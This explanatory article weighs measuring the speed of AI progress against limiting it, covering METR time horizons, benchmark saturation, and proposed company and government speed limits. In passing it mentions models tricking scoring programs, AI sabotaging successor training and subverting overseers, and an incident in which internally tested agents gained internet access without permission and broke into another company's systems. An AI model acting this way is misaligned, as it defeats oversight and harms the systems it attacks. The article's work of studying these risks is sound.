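# Can tracking AI progress prevent sudden surprises? Measuring the speed of AI development versus limiting it

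## What it means to measure, and to limit, the speed of AI progress

The speed of AI progress is the rate at which AI systems gain abilities such as writing software, proving theorems or finding security flaws. Researchers inside and outside AI companies try to measure it. In September 2026, Dario Amodei, the head of Claude's developer, Anthropic, argued in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that developers must also slow the rate at which they make models more capable, so that work on preventing harm has time to keep up. Two months later, in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, he named speed limits as one of five principles for legislation.

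In this debate, a "speedometer" means any regular measurement of how capable AI systems are or how fast they improve. A "speed limit" is a rule or commitment that caps or delays progress in capability, regardless of what measurements show about its cause. People disagree about which of the two could protect society from a sudden, harmful surprise.

People often compare AI development to driving. In August 2026 Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, likened it to driving "a car that only has an accelerator pedal and no brake pedal" in *Import AI 468*, an issue of his newsletter on AI research. He added that the car also lacks telemetry, so nobody knows its speed or the state of its engine. Clark was commenting on 23 policy ideas from the Institute for Progress, a think tank, and he wanted ways both to slow AI development and to monitor it. Others use the same comparison to argue that measuring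 the speed of AI development does not reduce it.

### How developers make and test a frontier model

A frontier model is one at or near the highest capability anyone has reached. Developers train it in two stages. In pretraining, they run a very large body of text through a neural network and repeatedly adjust the network to predict the next piece of text better. In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki (2026), describes this as training a predictor or, equivalently, a compressor, since text a program predicts well takes less space to store. The pretraining loss is the network's prediction error on unseen text, and lower is better.

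In the next stage, reinforcement learning, the model attempts a task, a person or a program scores the attempt, and training makes high-scoring behaviour more likely. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, writes in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026) that models learn at this stage to solve science problems, write code and behave as helpful, honest assistants. Pretraining loss does not measure this learning. In *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (2026), Ben Lorica points to two OpenAI models, GPT-4o and o3, whose pretraining losses were roughly the same. GPT-4o had a capability score of 127 and o3 had 149, and much of the gain came from reinforcement learning.

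Researchers use benchmarks, fixed sets of tasks with an agreed way of scoring the answers, to measure what a finished model can do. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* describes a well-known one, SWE-bench. Each task gives the model the code of a real open-source project and a real bug report, and the model must write a change that fixes the bug and passes the project's tests. Within two years, models' scores rose from low single digits to nearly full marks.

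A benchmark is "saturated" when the best models score about as high as the test allows, and it then stops being informative. Understanding AI, a newsletter, gives the example of MMLU, a test with questions from many academic subjects. Frontier models have all scored between 88% and 93% on it since 2024, and differences that small could be noise. A perfect score is often impossible because question sets contain ambiguous or unsolvable items. Researchers then write a harder test, but its scores can't be compared directly with the old ones. Two kinds of measure are meant to track progress across these changes. A capabilities index combines many benchmarks into a single score, so that models from different years can be compared. A time horizon is the length of task that a model completes half the time, measured by how long the task takes a skilled human.

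### Why progress might speed itself up

AI companies use their best models to help build better ones. *When AI Builds AI* (Toner, Beers and colleagues, 2026) reports on a workshop about this practice that Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology held in July 2025. The report uses "automation" to mean any use of AI that speeds up the work of improving AI. The extreme case is recursive self-improvement, in which an AI system designs and develops its own successor without human direction. Anthropic wrote in mid-2026 that the field had not reached this point and that reaching it was not inevitable, but that it could happen before most institutions are ready.

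The worry is about a feedback loop. A company's supply of research labour normally grows about as fast as it can hire. If models supply the labour, a better model provides more and better labour, which produces the next model sooner. Whether progress keeps accelerating depends on what happens to the parts of the work that AI cannot yet do, and Toner and colleagues found that their experts held four different views of this.

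In the explosive scenario, AI gives researchers a boost of perhaps 20% at first. As it takes over more of the work, the boost grows to tenfold, a hundredfold and then a thousandfold, and no obstacle delays progress for long. In the "fizzle", automation goes just as far, but each round of research yields too little improvement to sustain the next, and capabilities level off. In a third scenario, humans keep finding new ways to contribute that progress requires and AI cannot provide. Progress may then be very fast, with people still central to it.

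The remaining picture is named after Amdahl's law, a rule from computer engineering. If AI does a share *p* of the work *s* times as fast, and the rest continues at its old pace, the whole goes 1/((1 − *p*) + *p*/*s*) times as fast. If AI does 80% of the work ten times as fast, the whole goes about 3.6 times as fast. Even if AI does that 80% instantly, the whole goes only five times as fast, because the other 20% takes as long as before. Anthropic experienced a mild version of this when Claude was writing most of the company's code and human review of the code became the bottleneck.

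The workshop's participants were not sure that good data would soon show which picture is right. Models at the time had trouble operating a mouse and keyboard. Someone expecting a plateau might take this as a limit on general intelligence, while someone expecting an explosion might take it as a fault in the software tools that would soon be fixed. Toner and colleagues concluded that an intelligence explosion may be hard both to detect in advance and to rule out.

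### Level, speed and acceleration

A single benchmark score measures a level of capability, not the speed of progress. Two scores from different dates give a rate of change, and it takes at least three to show acceleration. The level helps show whether a model can do something dangerous today. We can use the rate to estimate how long it will be until a later model can, but that estimate becomes outdated if progress accelerates.

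AI capability has no fixed unit like the kilometre, so its speed is harder to measure and limit than a car's. Going from 40% to 50% on a test may not be the same gain in ability as going from 80% to 90%, and no measure outside the test can show whether it is.

Time horizons are measured in minutes, which are real units, but they still don't settle whether progress is speeding up. They come from METR, a non-profit organisation that evaluates AI models, and Anthropic quotes three of them. In March 2024 Claude Opus 3 could do software tasks that take a person about four minutes. A year later Claude Sonnet 3.7 managed about an hour and a half, and a year after that Claude Opus 4.6 managed 12 hours. Progress sped up about sevenfold if we count the minutes added each year (86, then 630), but it slowed down if we count doublings (about four and a half, then three). Three models are far too few to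 establish a trend, but even with more, someone would have to decide whether equal steps of ability are equal numbers of minutes or equal numbers of doublings, because the data don't determine that.

*The “Length” of “Horizons”* is sceptical of time horizons as a measure of AI progress. It questions whether hours of work can be a common measure of difficulty for tasks as different as shovelling a canal across Mexico, factoring a number with a trillion digits, and persuading Vladimir Putin to end the war in Ukraine. METR itself published a note in January (METR, 2026) in which one of the time-horizon paper's main authors said that many people overstate the precision of the measurements.

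AI progress has no unit, but some comparisons of its speed do not depend on the choice of scale. Suppose a score *x* changes over time at the rate *x*′, and someone redraws the scale with a smooth increasing function *f*. The rate on the new scale is *f*′(*x*) · *x*′. Over a long stretch, *f*′(*x*) changes as the score moves, so redrawing the scale can turn "twice as fast as three years ago" into almost any other ratio. At a sudden bend, *f*′(*x*) is the same just before and just after, so the ratio of the two speeds is the same on both scales. A sharp break in the trend of one instrument is therefore better evidence of a change of pace than a comparison between distant years, provided the instrument itself did not change at that moment. A capabilities index, for example, can bend merely because its makers added tests that suit the newest models.

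Different measures of AI progress show different breaks in the trend. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra and Denain, 2026) found that OpenAI's loss measure has improved about seven times faster since early 2026 than it did from 2022 through 2025. An earlier break came with "reasoning" models, which work through a problem at length before answering. *Have AI capabilities accelerated*, a study of four measures by the research group Epoch AI, found that these models improved roughly two to three times as fast as other models on three of the measures. The fourth showed no acceleration. If all four measured the same quantity on different scales, a real acceleration would appear in each, so at least some of them must be measuring different things or measuring them poorly. The sevenfold figure describes prediction error on one company's test data, so it does not show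 that models are becoming useful or dangerous seven times faster.

### The case for measuring and the case for limits

The argument for measurement assumes that dangerous abilities develop gradually, so a model that can do half of something harmful appears before one that can do all of it. Regular tests would let people notice the first model and prepare for the second. In *Does AI Progress Have a Speed Limit?*, a conversation with Ajeya Cotra published in April 2025, the Princeton computer scientist Arvind Narayanan said that if no early warning came, the most likely reason would be that people had done too little of the right kind of measurement. He also thought that anyone calling for government intervention should name something observable and continuous that would justify it. Without that, he argued, the call has the same structure as a demand for costly preparations in case aliens land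 tomorrow.

Measurement can also make agreement easier. A speaker in *Challenges in Creating “If-Then Commitments” for Extreme Security* observes that much of the disagreement over AI policy comes from different hunches about how quickly powerful systems will arrive. In an if-then commitment, a developer promises to take certain precautions if tests show a certain dangerous ability. People can sign the same promise whether they expect that ability in one year or in twenty.

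A measurement, however, changes nothing unless someone looks at it, has the power to act, and wants to. *Measuring Is Not Enough Anymore* (2026) goes further and argues that the best-known measurements may do harm. Its author once built a task for METR's test suite and is now "less proud" of such work. The essay's main evidence is a January 2026 article in which two partners at the venture capital firm Sequoia cited METR's graph as the one exponential curve to bet on. If investors use the graph more than the public does, it speeds up the AI progress it was supposed to warn about. The essay compares the graph to Moore's law, a forecast of steady growth in computer chips that chip makers came to treat as a schedule they had to keep.

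In a reply to *Measuring Is Not Enough Anymore* on the forum LessWrong, a reader disputed the comparison, arguing that METR's graph cannot have driven models that came out before its release on March 19, 2025. The reader also thought that the link between computing power and capability is closer to a law of physics than to a schedule. The point about dates is correct but does not answer the essay's complaint, which is mostly about money that arrived after the graph's release. The essay supports that complaint with only one investors' article and a guess that venture capitalists follow each other. It also says that governments seem to learn from the graph. The evidence that measurement accelerates AI is therefore weak, though the claim that measurement alone does not slow AI hardly needs evidence.

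Cotra, who advised the charitable funder Open Philanthropy at the time, raised the hardest case for Narayanan's view. She asked what should happen if researchers ran the first proper trial and discovered that AI could already talk high-school students through making smallpox. Narayanan, a firm believer in measurement, replied that he hoped earlier testing would show the danger approaching, and that he would rather control the materials than the models. When pressed, he granted that some version of a pause could be warranted if the evidence was compelling and the pause would really keep the ability from attackers.

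Nobody can enforce a limit on the speed of AI development without measuring that speed, and Anthropic notes that a credible pause must specify what triggers it, what lifts it and who adjudicates. It is also unclear exactly what to limit. Many people now speak of "pacing", which the policy writer Anton Leicht (2026) distinguishes from a pause in *Putting Pacing Into Practice*. Pacing means choosing how fast development goes, faster when security and resilience are in good shape and slower when they are not. He adds that no one yet knows what this would mean in practice. *How Can AI Labs Incorporate Risks From AI Accelerating AI Progress*, a proposal for company safety policies from the research group Forethought, lists "AI development speed limits" and "better measurement" side by side. Pairing them seems natural, though it leaves open how much each could do without the other.

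### Four kinds of surprise

"Surprise" covers several failures, and they need different remedies.

Sometimes nobody measured the ability in question. Toner and colleagues ranked the skills of AI research from software engineering at the bottom, through running experiments and having ideas, to setting the direction of a whole research programme. They knew of benchmarks for the first two skills but none for the last two. Tests also rarely include "messy" tasks, which have vague instructions and involve other people, because clean tasks are much easier to mark. The remedy for these gaps is more measurement, as Narayanan would say.

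In other cases insiders know and the public does not, as happened recently with OpenAI's loss figures. Cotra and Denain place the bend in the curve in February 2026, but outsiders first saw the curve nine months later, when Pachocki published it on November 22. OpenAI had the numbers as they came in, though it could hardly have recognised the bend in February, since it takes several later models to tell a bend from a lucky result. The workshop participants feared a much larger version, in which AI research accelerates enormously inside companies and the public finds out when the resulting systems start to act in the world. Disclosure would help with that problem, but more tests would not.

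A third failure occurs when people extrapolate a trend from good public data. The Sequoia partners took METR's trend, a doubling about every seven months, and predicted that AI agents would reliably do a human expert's full day of work by 2028 and a full year's by 2034. According to Anthropic, the doubling time had already shortened to about four months, and Claude Opus 4.6 was managing 12-hour tasks in the spring of 2026. Definitions explain some of the gap, because a time horizon is the length of task that a model completes half the time, which nobody would call reliable. But errors in a growth rate compound. Going from an eight-hour day to a 2,000-hour working year requires about eight doublings, which would take four years and eight months at the seven-month rate but two years and eight months at the four-month rate.

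Lastly, a correct, public warning can still come too late, because its usefulness depends on how long the response takes. In Cotra's smallpox example, the trial works perfectly, but the danger is already there when the result comes in.

### Usable warning time

Usable warning time is the time left before a dangerous capability arrives, minus the delay in detecting it, minus the time needed to respond:

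usable warning time = time to danger − detection delay − response time

Warning time can run out quickly. In an invented example, the first detectable sign of a dangerous ability appears 12 months before the ability itself. Evaluators test models every three months and publish the results two months after each test, and a government then needs nine months to put a rule into force. If the sign appears just in time for a test, the rule takes effect 11 months later, one month before the ability appears. If the sign appears just after a test, it goes undetected for three more months, so the rule takes effect after 14 months, two months after the ability appears.

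If progress is twice as fast, the 12 months become six, the other numbers stay the same, and no warning time is left. The table shows some variations.

| Situation | Time to danger (months) | Detection delay | Response time | Usable warning time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting case | 12 | 2 to 5 | 9 | +1 to −2 |
| Progress twice as fast | 6 | 2 to 5 | 9 | −5 to −8 |
| Twice as fast, instant detection | 6 | 0 | 9 | −3 |
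| Twice as fast, response prepared in advance | 6 | 2 to 5 | 1 | +3 to 0 |
| Progress at half the original speed | 24 | 2 to 5 | 9 | +13 to +10 |

Better instruments shorten only the detection delay. If the response takes longer than the danger takes to arrive, even instant detection is too late. Agreeing on a response beforehand helps more in this example, which is why if-then commitments are attractive, but they also fail if nobody runs the test that is supposed to trigger them. A speed limit lengthens the time to danger, but only if it is already in force when the warning sign appears. A government that starts drafting the limit after the warning must wait the same nine months for it as for any other rule.

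The calculation also treats the time to danger as fixed, but that time shrinks if progress accelerates. Suppose the public learns of the sign after five months, when the danger is seven months away at the old pace. If the pace doubles that week, the danger is only three and a half months away, while the rule still takes nine months.

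## Early arguments about company speed limits and about seeing fast progress coming

In the spring of 2025, about a year before the faster progress of 2026, researchers had sketched a speed limit for AI companies and were arguing about whether it was needed. Tom Davidson released Forethought's proposal for company safety policies on March 24, 2025, and called it a rough research note. Another Forethought report lists the same text as a draft from 2024. In a conversation published in April 2025, Narayanan argued that the outside world already limits the speed of AI, and Cotra doubted that this would help if the fast progress happened inside a company.

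### Davidson's threshold and warning signs

Davidson was worried about software progress, meaning better algorithms, data and tools that improve AI without more chips. He thought the need for chips restrains competition in two ways. Companies have to wait for new chips or the money to buy them, and each can estimate roughly how many chips its rivals have, so it can rule out a rival secretly racing ahead. If AI produces rapid software progress on existing chips, companies no longer have to wait and can no longer judge each other's speed, so each may feel it has to rush. One company might also gain illegitimate power by controlling an AI workforce that does as much thinking as millions of top experts.

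Davidson set the danger level at AI that makes a company's software progress three times as fast as in 2020–23. A company that used to halve the computing power needed to train a given model every 12 months would then halve it every four months, an eightfold reduction in a year. He compared this to going from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4 in one year on the same computers. He thought this speed-up would probably require AI to automate more than three-quarters of the tasks in AI research. Amdahl's law gives a similar answer. If AI does three-quarters of the work nine times as fast, the research as a whole goes three times as fast.

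Companies should act before that point, when the pace doubles. Davidson's warning sign is three years' worth of software progress in 18 months, plausibly because of AI, and he wanted companies to measure their progress every two months to catch it. The long window guards against mistaking a lucky streak for a trend, but it also delays the warning. Suppose a company's pace triples overnight. The sign appears only nine months later, when the last 18 months contain nine months of progress at the old pace and 27 months' worth at the new one, or three years' worth in total. Davidson allowed a shorter window, one year's progress in six months, when AI is very likely the cause. Even then, the sign would appear three months after the jump.

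Davidson knew that this sign would fail if progress accelerated suddenly, so he added a test of the model itself. A company might give the model ten AI research tasks, chosen so that a model unable to do five of them could not plausibly triple the pace of progress. The test only has to rule out a large speed-up, which is much easier than estimating its size.

### The speed limit and its exceptions

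Davidson wanted the company to pause if either sign appeared, unless it had security good enough to stop a government from stealing its models, safeguards against AI systems that sabotage the training of their successors, and an outside body to approve its most important decisions. He gave speed limits "somewhat lower priority" than these protections. Under such a limit, a company would work out how fast it could safely improve its models with its current procedures, and would promise in its safety policy not to go faster.

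He gave no formula for the fastest safe rate, but his reasons suggest how a company might find that rate. Faster progress requires more frequent testing and quicker decisions by outside overseers. It also leaves less time to discover risks that nobody thought to test for, and less time for employees to report that the company is breaking its own policy. The slowest of these processes should therefore set the limit. For example, if a company has to review its safety each time its software doubles in efficiency, and a proper review takes two months, efficiency should not double more than once every two months. The company could raise this limit by speeding up its reviews, but it could also cheat by making them less thorough, which is one reason to have outsiders approve any increase.

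In the same list, Davidson asked for better measurement, which a speed limit depends on. He also wanted forecasts, including hypothetical ones, so that a company could prepare for risks that grow as it speeds up. A company might predict that a training run of a certain size would make it three times as fast and that one ten times larger would make it five times as fast. Regulators could then decide what safety standards to require before anyone used that much computing power.

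Davidson allowed two ways around the limit. A company could exceed it to avoid falling behind "a demonstrably less cautious competitor", or it could write a new policy with a higher limit. The competitor exception makes sense because little is gained if a careful company slows down and a careless one reaches the same capability first. But it is unclear how a company would demonstrate a rival's carelessness, and he thought that software progress is hard to observe from outside. If the company needs proof, it can hardly ever use the exception and will be tempted to rewrite its policy instead. If suspicion is enough, two companies that each consider themselves the careful one can both use the exception, leaving neither with a limit.

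Despite this objection, the limit would still restrain some companies. A company far ahead of its rivals, which is also the one most able to seize power, could not claim that slowing down would put it behind. Companies that had all made the same promise and let outsiders check it would also have little excuse to exceed the limit. But the exception removes most of the limit's force between close rivals who can't see each other's work, and these companies are under the most pressure to rush.

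A rule that binds every rival would avoid this problem. In *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026), including Davidson, suggest that governments consider limiting how much capabilities can increase within a given period. They also want tools for verifying agreements on pacing, because of the competitive pressure to race ahead. They warn that a government could abuse such powers by slowing every company except a favoured one.

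### Signs of a software-driven acceleration

Davidson's threshold matters most if faster research leads to still faster research. Two days after his note, Forethought published *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), by Daniel Eth and Davidson, which examines whether software progress could keep accelerating on a fixed stock of computers once AI did all the research.

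A small model in the report shows what this depends on. One AI researcher writes one paper a month, and two papers double the efficiency of the software, so after two months the same computers can run two researchers. Later improvements are harder to find. If the next doubling takes three papers, the two researchers finish it in a month and a half, and each later doubling takes three-quarters as long as the one before. If the next doubling takes six papers instead, they need three months, and progress keeps slowing. Progress accelerates only if each doubling takes less than twice as much research as the last.

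Economists summarise this in a number, *r*, which is how many times software doubles when total research effort doubles. Progress accelerates when *r* is above 1. Eth and Davidson guessed that *r* was about 1 to 4, then lowered this to about 0.5 to 2 because a fixed number of computers limits how many experiments researchers can run. Eighteen months later, Chan and colleagues cited central estimates of 1.2 to 1.9 for three areas of AI research, but the uncertainty range extended below 1 for two of them. They also found that a software-driven explosion would be impossible if useful experiments had to grow in proportion to the largest models, and that whether they do could not yet be determined from the data. This evidence makes a runaway acceleration plausible but doesn't show that it will happen.

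If it did happen, rules based on computing power would soon be out of date. Suppose a law requires safety tests for every model trained with more than a certain amount of computation. Forethought estimated that software efficiency was doubling about every six months, so a year later a company could train an equally capable model with a quarter of the computation. The report's rough guess was that efficiency would double every month or two after full automation. If it doubled every month, a year's progress would cut the computation needed to about one four-thousandth, and the law would not cover models far more capable than those it was written for. Counting chips would still show how much computation a company has, but would be a poor guide to what the company can do with it.

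Eth and Davidson therefore wanted someone to watch the companies' research and the strongest models they use internally. They proposed tracking three things: the rate of software progress, which companies would disclose to trusted outsiders; the ability of new models to do AI research tasks on their own; and how much existing AI tools raise employees' productivity. Companies would also commit to taking precautions before crossing a threshold, for example five times the recent pace of software progress. Eth and Davidson did not rely on tracking alone, because they warned that when the signs became clear, "it might be too late to implement necessary changes."

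Researchers have since been more specific about what to measure. In *Measuring AI R&D Automation*, Chan, Padarath and colleagues (2026) proposed tracking, among other things, how researchers spend their time and how often AI systems subvert the people overseeing them. But *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a review published in April 2026, found that the field still lacked real-time indicators that could warn of rapid gains. In September, Chan, Winter and colleagues still had no precise definition of when an intelligence explosion begins, which makes it hard to write a rule that takes effect at its start.

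### The outside world as a speed limit

Narayanan saw less need for a written limit because he thought AI progress already had a natural one. An agent that books travel has to encounter unusual cases and learn from its failures, much of the time in real organisations doing real work. The data arrives only as fast as the work gets done, and people are reluctant to let an unfinished system practise on them. A poor research report wastes some of the reader's time, while a shopping agent's mistake spends the user's money, and he thought this difference explained why research tools were already useful and shopping agents were not.

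The argument comes from *AI as Normal Technology*, a Knight First Amendment Institute essay that Narayanan wrote with the computer scientist Sayash Kapoor. The essay separates four stages, each with its own speed limit: the invention of AI methods, the development of products, people's decisions to use them, and the slower changes in how organisations work. In slides on the same theme, Narayanan pointed out that about 40% of American adults were using generative AI, but for only 0.5% to 3.5% of working hours. He argued that slow adoption also slows the development of better products, because AI now has to "learn by doing".

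He argued from this that if weak systems spread first, they cause small failures, and society builds up defences before stronger systems arrive. Measures that try to prevent any dangerous system from appearing can make the world more fragile, because people will have had no practice dealing with one when such a measure fails. He also thought that governments would lose legitimacy if they restricted people's freedom over speculative risks. Transparency and testing would restrict freedom much less and would show whether stronger action was necessary.

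Cotra feared that companies would use AI mainly to improve AI, and would put only enough effort into products to keep investors interested. They might train a system on millions of attempts at games, code and simulated tasks until it could learn a lawyer's job from 10,000 real examples instead of 10 million. When they then applied it to the outside world, people would encounter a flexible, capable system that using ChatGPT had not prepared them for. She hoped that AI would keep needing enormous amounts of data for each job, because harms would then appear in smaller forms first.

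She also noticed that they were asking about different moments. Narayanan was thinking of when AI will have transformed most of the economy, which depends on cautious users such as hospitals and law firms. Cotra was thinking of the first disastrous use, which depends on the least cautious user, so slow average adoption is weak evidence about when it will happen.

### What would have changed their minds

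Cotra and Narayanan discussed several observations that could show which of their views is right. Cotra asked what Narayanan would think if outsiders could see inside the companies and found them rapidly deferring to AI, with systems doing the work of team leaders, buying supplies and moving large sums of money. Narayanan said that this would be very strong evidence and would substantially change his views. Some of this evidence has appeared. Chan and colleagues report that research staff at leading companies delegate core tasks to teams of AI systems, and that at Anthropic the share of research and development work that AI completed with only high-level supervision rose from 1% to 26% between March and August 2026. These findings cover research and engineering, and don't show that companies are handing over their finances or strategy.

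Narayanan would also have changed his mind if a company had developed a real-world skill almost entirely in the laboratory. The evidence on this is mixed. An automated system produced a paper that passed peer review at a workshop of a leading machine-learning conference, though such workshops can have lower standards than the main conference. Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) ran their own test of open-ended research and report in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* that expert reviewers clearly rejected the papers frontier agents wrote for it. They see a "growing chasm" between tasks with checkable answers and tasks without them. This supports Narayanan's original view for now, though the three take self-improvement seriously enough that they plan to repeat the test regularly with newer models.

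The two also discussed a general personal assistant that could send emails and book flights well enough for Narayanan to want to use it. He said it would have been "a big shift" if one had appeared by 2026. Its absence would not have counted against Cotra's view, because she expected companies to neglect such products while they worked on AI research. In November 2025, Narayanan and Kapoor wrote a joint statement, Asterisk's *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology*, with three forecasters who expect AI to transform the world within a decade. Both sides said they would not be very surprised if AI still couldn't reliably book a flight at the end of 2029. AI's continued inability to book flights would therefore be poor evidence that progress inside the companies is slow.

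Narayanan argued that a shift in the balance of cyberattacks towards attackers as models improve would justify considering slowing AI development. He wanted regular contests between automated attackers and defenders to measure this shift. Chan and colleagues still treated the question as open in 2026. They thought AI might speed up both sides equally, but that slow procedures in human organisations could hold the defenders back.

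### Dangers that begin inside a laboratory

Narayanan's speed limit is weakest in AI research itself. An AI company that uses its own models is a real organisation, so the models can learn on the job there without waiting for anyone else to adopt them. Feedback is also fast, as Chan and colleagues point out. An agent can change training code, run it and see whether the change helped, while in biology it may have to wait for slow and costly experiments. The outside world may therefore limit how soon AI develops new medicines without limiting how soon it improves AI.

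Narayanan and Kapoor also count on slow adoption for protection. According to a guide on their newsletter, also named AI as Normal Technology, benefits and risks arise when people deploy AI, not when they develop it. An incident in 2026 contradicts this, at least if deployment means release to customers. Agents that OpenAI was testing internally gained internet access without permission and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, another AI company. Slow adoption gives the public time to prepare for products, but it did not protect Hugging Face from another company's internal test. The incident does support Narayanan's advice to assume that every model can escape and to build defences outside the laboratory.

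The AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, a reply from the forecasters' side, goes further and predicts that self-improvement will make the supposed limits on AI irrelevant. Fast progress in research alone doesn't establish this, since a system that is excellent at improving software may still lack data about the rest of the world. But in the Asterisk statement, Narayanan and Kapoor accept that rapid, secret improvement would be dangerous, and they acknowledge that their whole thesis is more likely to be wrong if AI achieves recursive self-improvement.

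Both sides therefore want to know what happens inside the companies. Cotra, who has since joined METR, called for early warning systems and transparency requirements in an interview with Robert Wiblin recorded in October 2025. Narayanan had asked her why anyone would pursue heavy restrictions if even this lighter measure proved impossible. Governments have still not fully adopted it. Chan and colleagues write that mandatory reporting rules either do not properly cover companies' use of AI in their own research or do not specify what companies must measure.

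Even good reporting might come too late. Transformer's *Dario Amodei’s warnings don’t add up* criticises the plan to pass transparency laws first and use the evidence they produce to write binding rules later. California passed its transparency law, SB 53, in September 2025, nearly three years after ChatGPT's release in November 2022. Amodei expected "powerful AI" within one or two years. If binding rules took as long as SB 53, they would come into force after the danger had arrived.

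## METR's time horizons: tracking public models from outside

Outsiders can test the models that companies sell without a reporting law. METR's time horizons are the best-known result of such tests, and they show how much warning people can get without access to a company's own data. Bloom, Broadley and colleagues (2025) introduced the measure in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* because benchmark scores did not show what AI could do in practice. In a post of the same title (2025), METR explained that it measures the length of tasks because longer jobs were harder for AI agents, which usually had the skills for each step but struggled to string many steps together.

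### How METR measures a time horizon

METR starts with a set of self-contained tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. A program can check the result of each task. A long task has to be a single piece of work, such as debugging a complex system in which each fix reveals another bug. A thousand one-hour maths problems do not count as a thousand-hour task, because a thousand people could do them at the same time.

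Skilled people then do the tasks as fast as they can, with the same instructions and tools the models will get. They have about five years of relevant experience on average, according to *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, METR's page of latest results. METR takes the geometric mean of the successful times, which gives one very slow person less weight than an ordinary average would. If one person needs an hour and another needs four, the task counts as two hours long. These people have never seen the project, so METR compares them to new hires or freelancers. Someone who already knew the code would probably finish sooner.

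Next, METR connects a model to software that lets it use tools, adjusts this setup on practice tasks, and gives the model six attempts at each task in a separate set. METR uses programs and human reviewers to check for attempts in which the model tricked the scoring program instead of doing the work.

METR then fits a curve that relates the model's chance of success to the length of the task. In a simple form, the curve is

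*p*(*t*) = 1 / (1 + (*t*/*h*)^*k*)

where *t* is the time a person needs, *k* sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer, and *h* is the time horizon. When *t* equals *h*, the chance of success is one half, whatever *k* is. Take an invented model with a horizon of two hours and a *k* of 1. It succeeds at 80% of half-hour tasks, 50% of two-hour tasks and 20% of eight-hour tasks. METR also publishes an 80% horizon, which for this model would be 30 minutes, a quarter of the 50% horizon.

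A two-hour horizon refers to tasks that take people two hours. Models typically finish the tasks they complete several times faster. The 50% success rate at that length is an average across tasks, and a model's chance of success can vary widely from one task to another. GPT-5, which had a horizon of about two hours and 17 minutes, always succeeded at about a third of the tasks that take people 90 minutes to three hours, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

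### From one hour to 27

In March 2025, Bloom and colleagues put the best model's horizon at about 50 minutes and found that horizons had doubled roughly every seven months since 2019. In *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026), METR recalculated many of its estimates with a larger set of tasks. The table gives four of those results, followed by a later one from Cotra's *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (2026).

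| Model | Release | 50% time horizon | Confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 3.7 | February 2025 | 1 hour | 32 minutes to 1 hour 46 minutes |
| o3 | April 2025 | 2 hours | 1 hour 14 minutes to 3 hours 21 minutes |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 3 hours 34 minutes | 1 hour 57 minutes to 8 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 5 hours 20 minutes | 2 hours 50 minutes to 12 hours 9 minutes |
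| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | about 12 hours | 5 hours 18 minutes to 66 hours |

The new tasks hardly changed Claude Sonnet 3.7's 56-minute horizon, but they raised GPT-5's from two hours and 17 minutes to more than three and a half hours.

*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, November 20, 2026) reported horizons of up to 27 hours for public models and a doubling time of about 3.6 months. Growing from one hour in March 2025 to 27 hours 20 months later takes about 4.8 doublings, or one every 4.2 months.

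The seven-month doubling time is an average over six years, going back to GPT-2. When METR counted only models since 2024 in its January update, it already got a doubling time of 89 days, which is shorter than 3.6 months. The estimate depends heavily on which years and tasks are included, so the drop from seven months to 3.6 doesn't show that progress suddenly became twice as fast in 2026.

The faster pace took a long time to establish. METR noted in its original report that horizons might have begun doubling every three to five months in 2024, but only six data points supported this, according to *METR Time Horizons*, a commentary on the January update. In August 2025, *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (Greenblatt, 2025) put the doubling time at about 135 days for 2025 and 185 days for 2024, and concluded that progress was probably somewhat faster than before, though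 not much faster. METR's January update gave 131 days for all models since 2023. Anyone who waited for that figure before responding learned of the change about ten months after METR first raised the possibility, and more than a year after the change began.

People can use the trend to estimate when models will reach a given level. A working month is about 167 hours, so going from 27 hours to a month takes about 2.6 doublings. Counting from November 2026, models would get there around June 2028 at the old pace of seven months per doubling (about 18 months), or around September 2027 at the new pace (about 9.5 months). This is an extrapolation, not a forecast. It assumes that the doubling time stays constant and that month-long tasks differ from shorter ones only in length.

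### Why measurement is getting harder

METR has few tasks that are long enough to challenge the newest models. Only 31 of the 228 tasks in the January set take people eight hours or more, and METR timed people on just five of those and estimated the rest. When a model can do most of the tasks, the curve crosses the 50% line beyond nearly all the data, so a few successes or failures can move the horizon by many hours. This is why the interval for Claude Opus 4.6 stretches from about five hours to 66. When METR listed Claude Mythos Preview in May 2026, it warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with this set.

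Cotra's forecasts of time horizons show how hard such readings are to use. In January 2026 she guessed that the longest horizon at the end of the year would be 24 hours. In March, after seeing the result for Opus 4.6, she wrote that her forecasts for software engineering already felt much too conservative. But METR's figure of 27 hours in November was close to her original guess.

The apparent slowdown between METR's February and November figures probably arises because the November tasks give lower readings than the old ones. If horizons double every 3.6 months, a horizon of 27 hours in November implies a little over four hours in early February, but METR measured about 12 hours for Opus 4.6 at that time. The 12-hour and 27-hour figures therefore should not be read as a single trend.

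Even a modest change in the tasks affects the measured speed. For models since 2023, METR's old set gave a doubling time of 165 days and its January set gave 131, with mostly the same models in both calculations. If a law had allowed at most one doubling every 150 days, AI companies would have complied according to the old tasks but not the new ones. A speed limit based on time horizons would therefore need a fixed set of tasks, but models would soon outgrow any fixed set.

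The tasks that Kinniment and colleagues added take people far longer than those in the original set. On their coding and optimisation tasks, models still usually matched or beat the skilled people METR tested. Faisal (2026), in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*, notes that the human times in the new set are mostly estimates. Real timings would be expensive, because METR would have to pay an expert for a week to time one week-long task, and it would get nothing usable if the expert failed.

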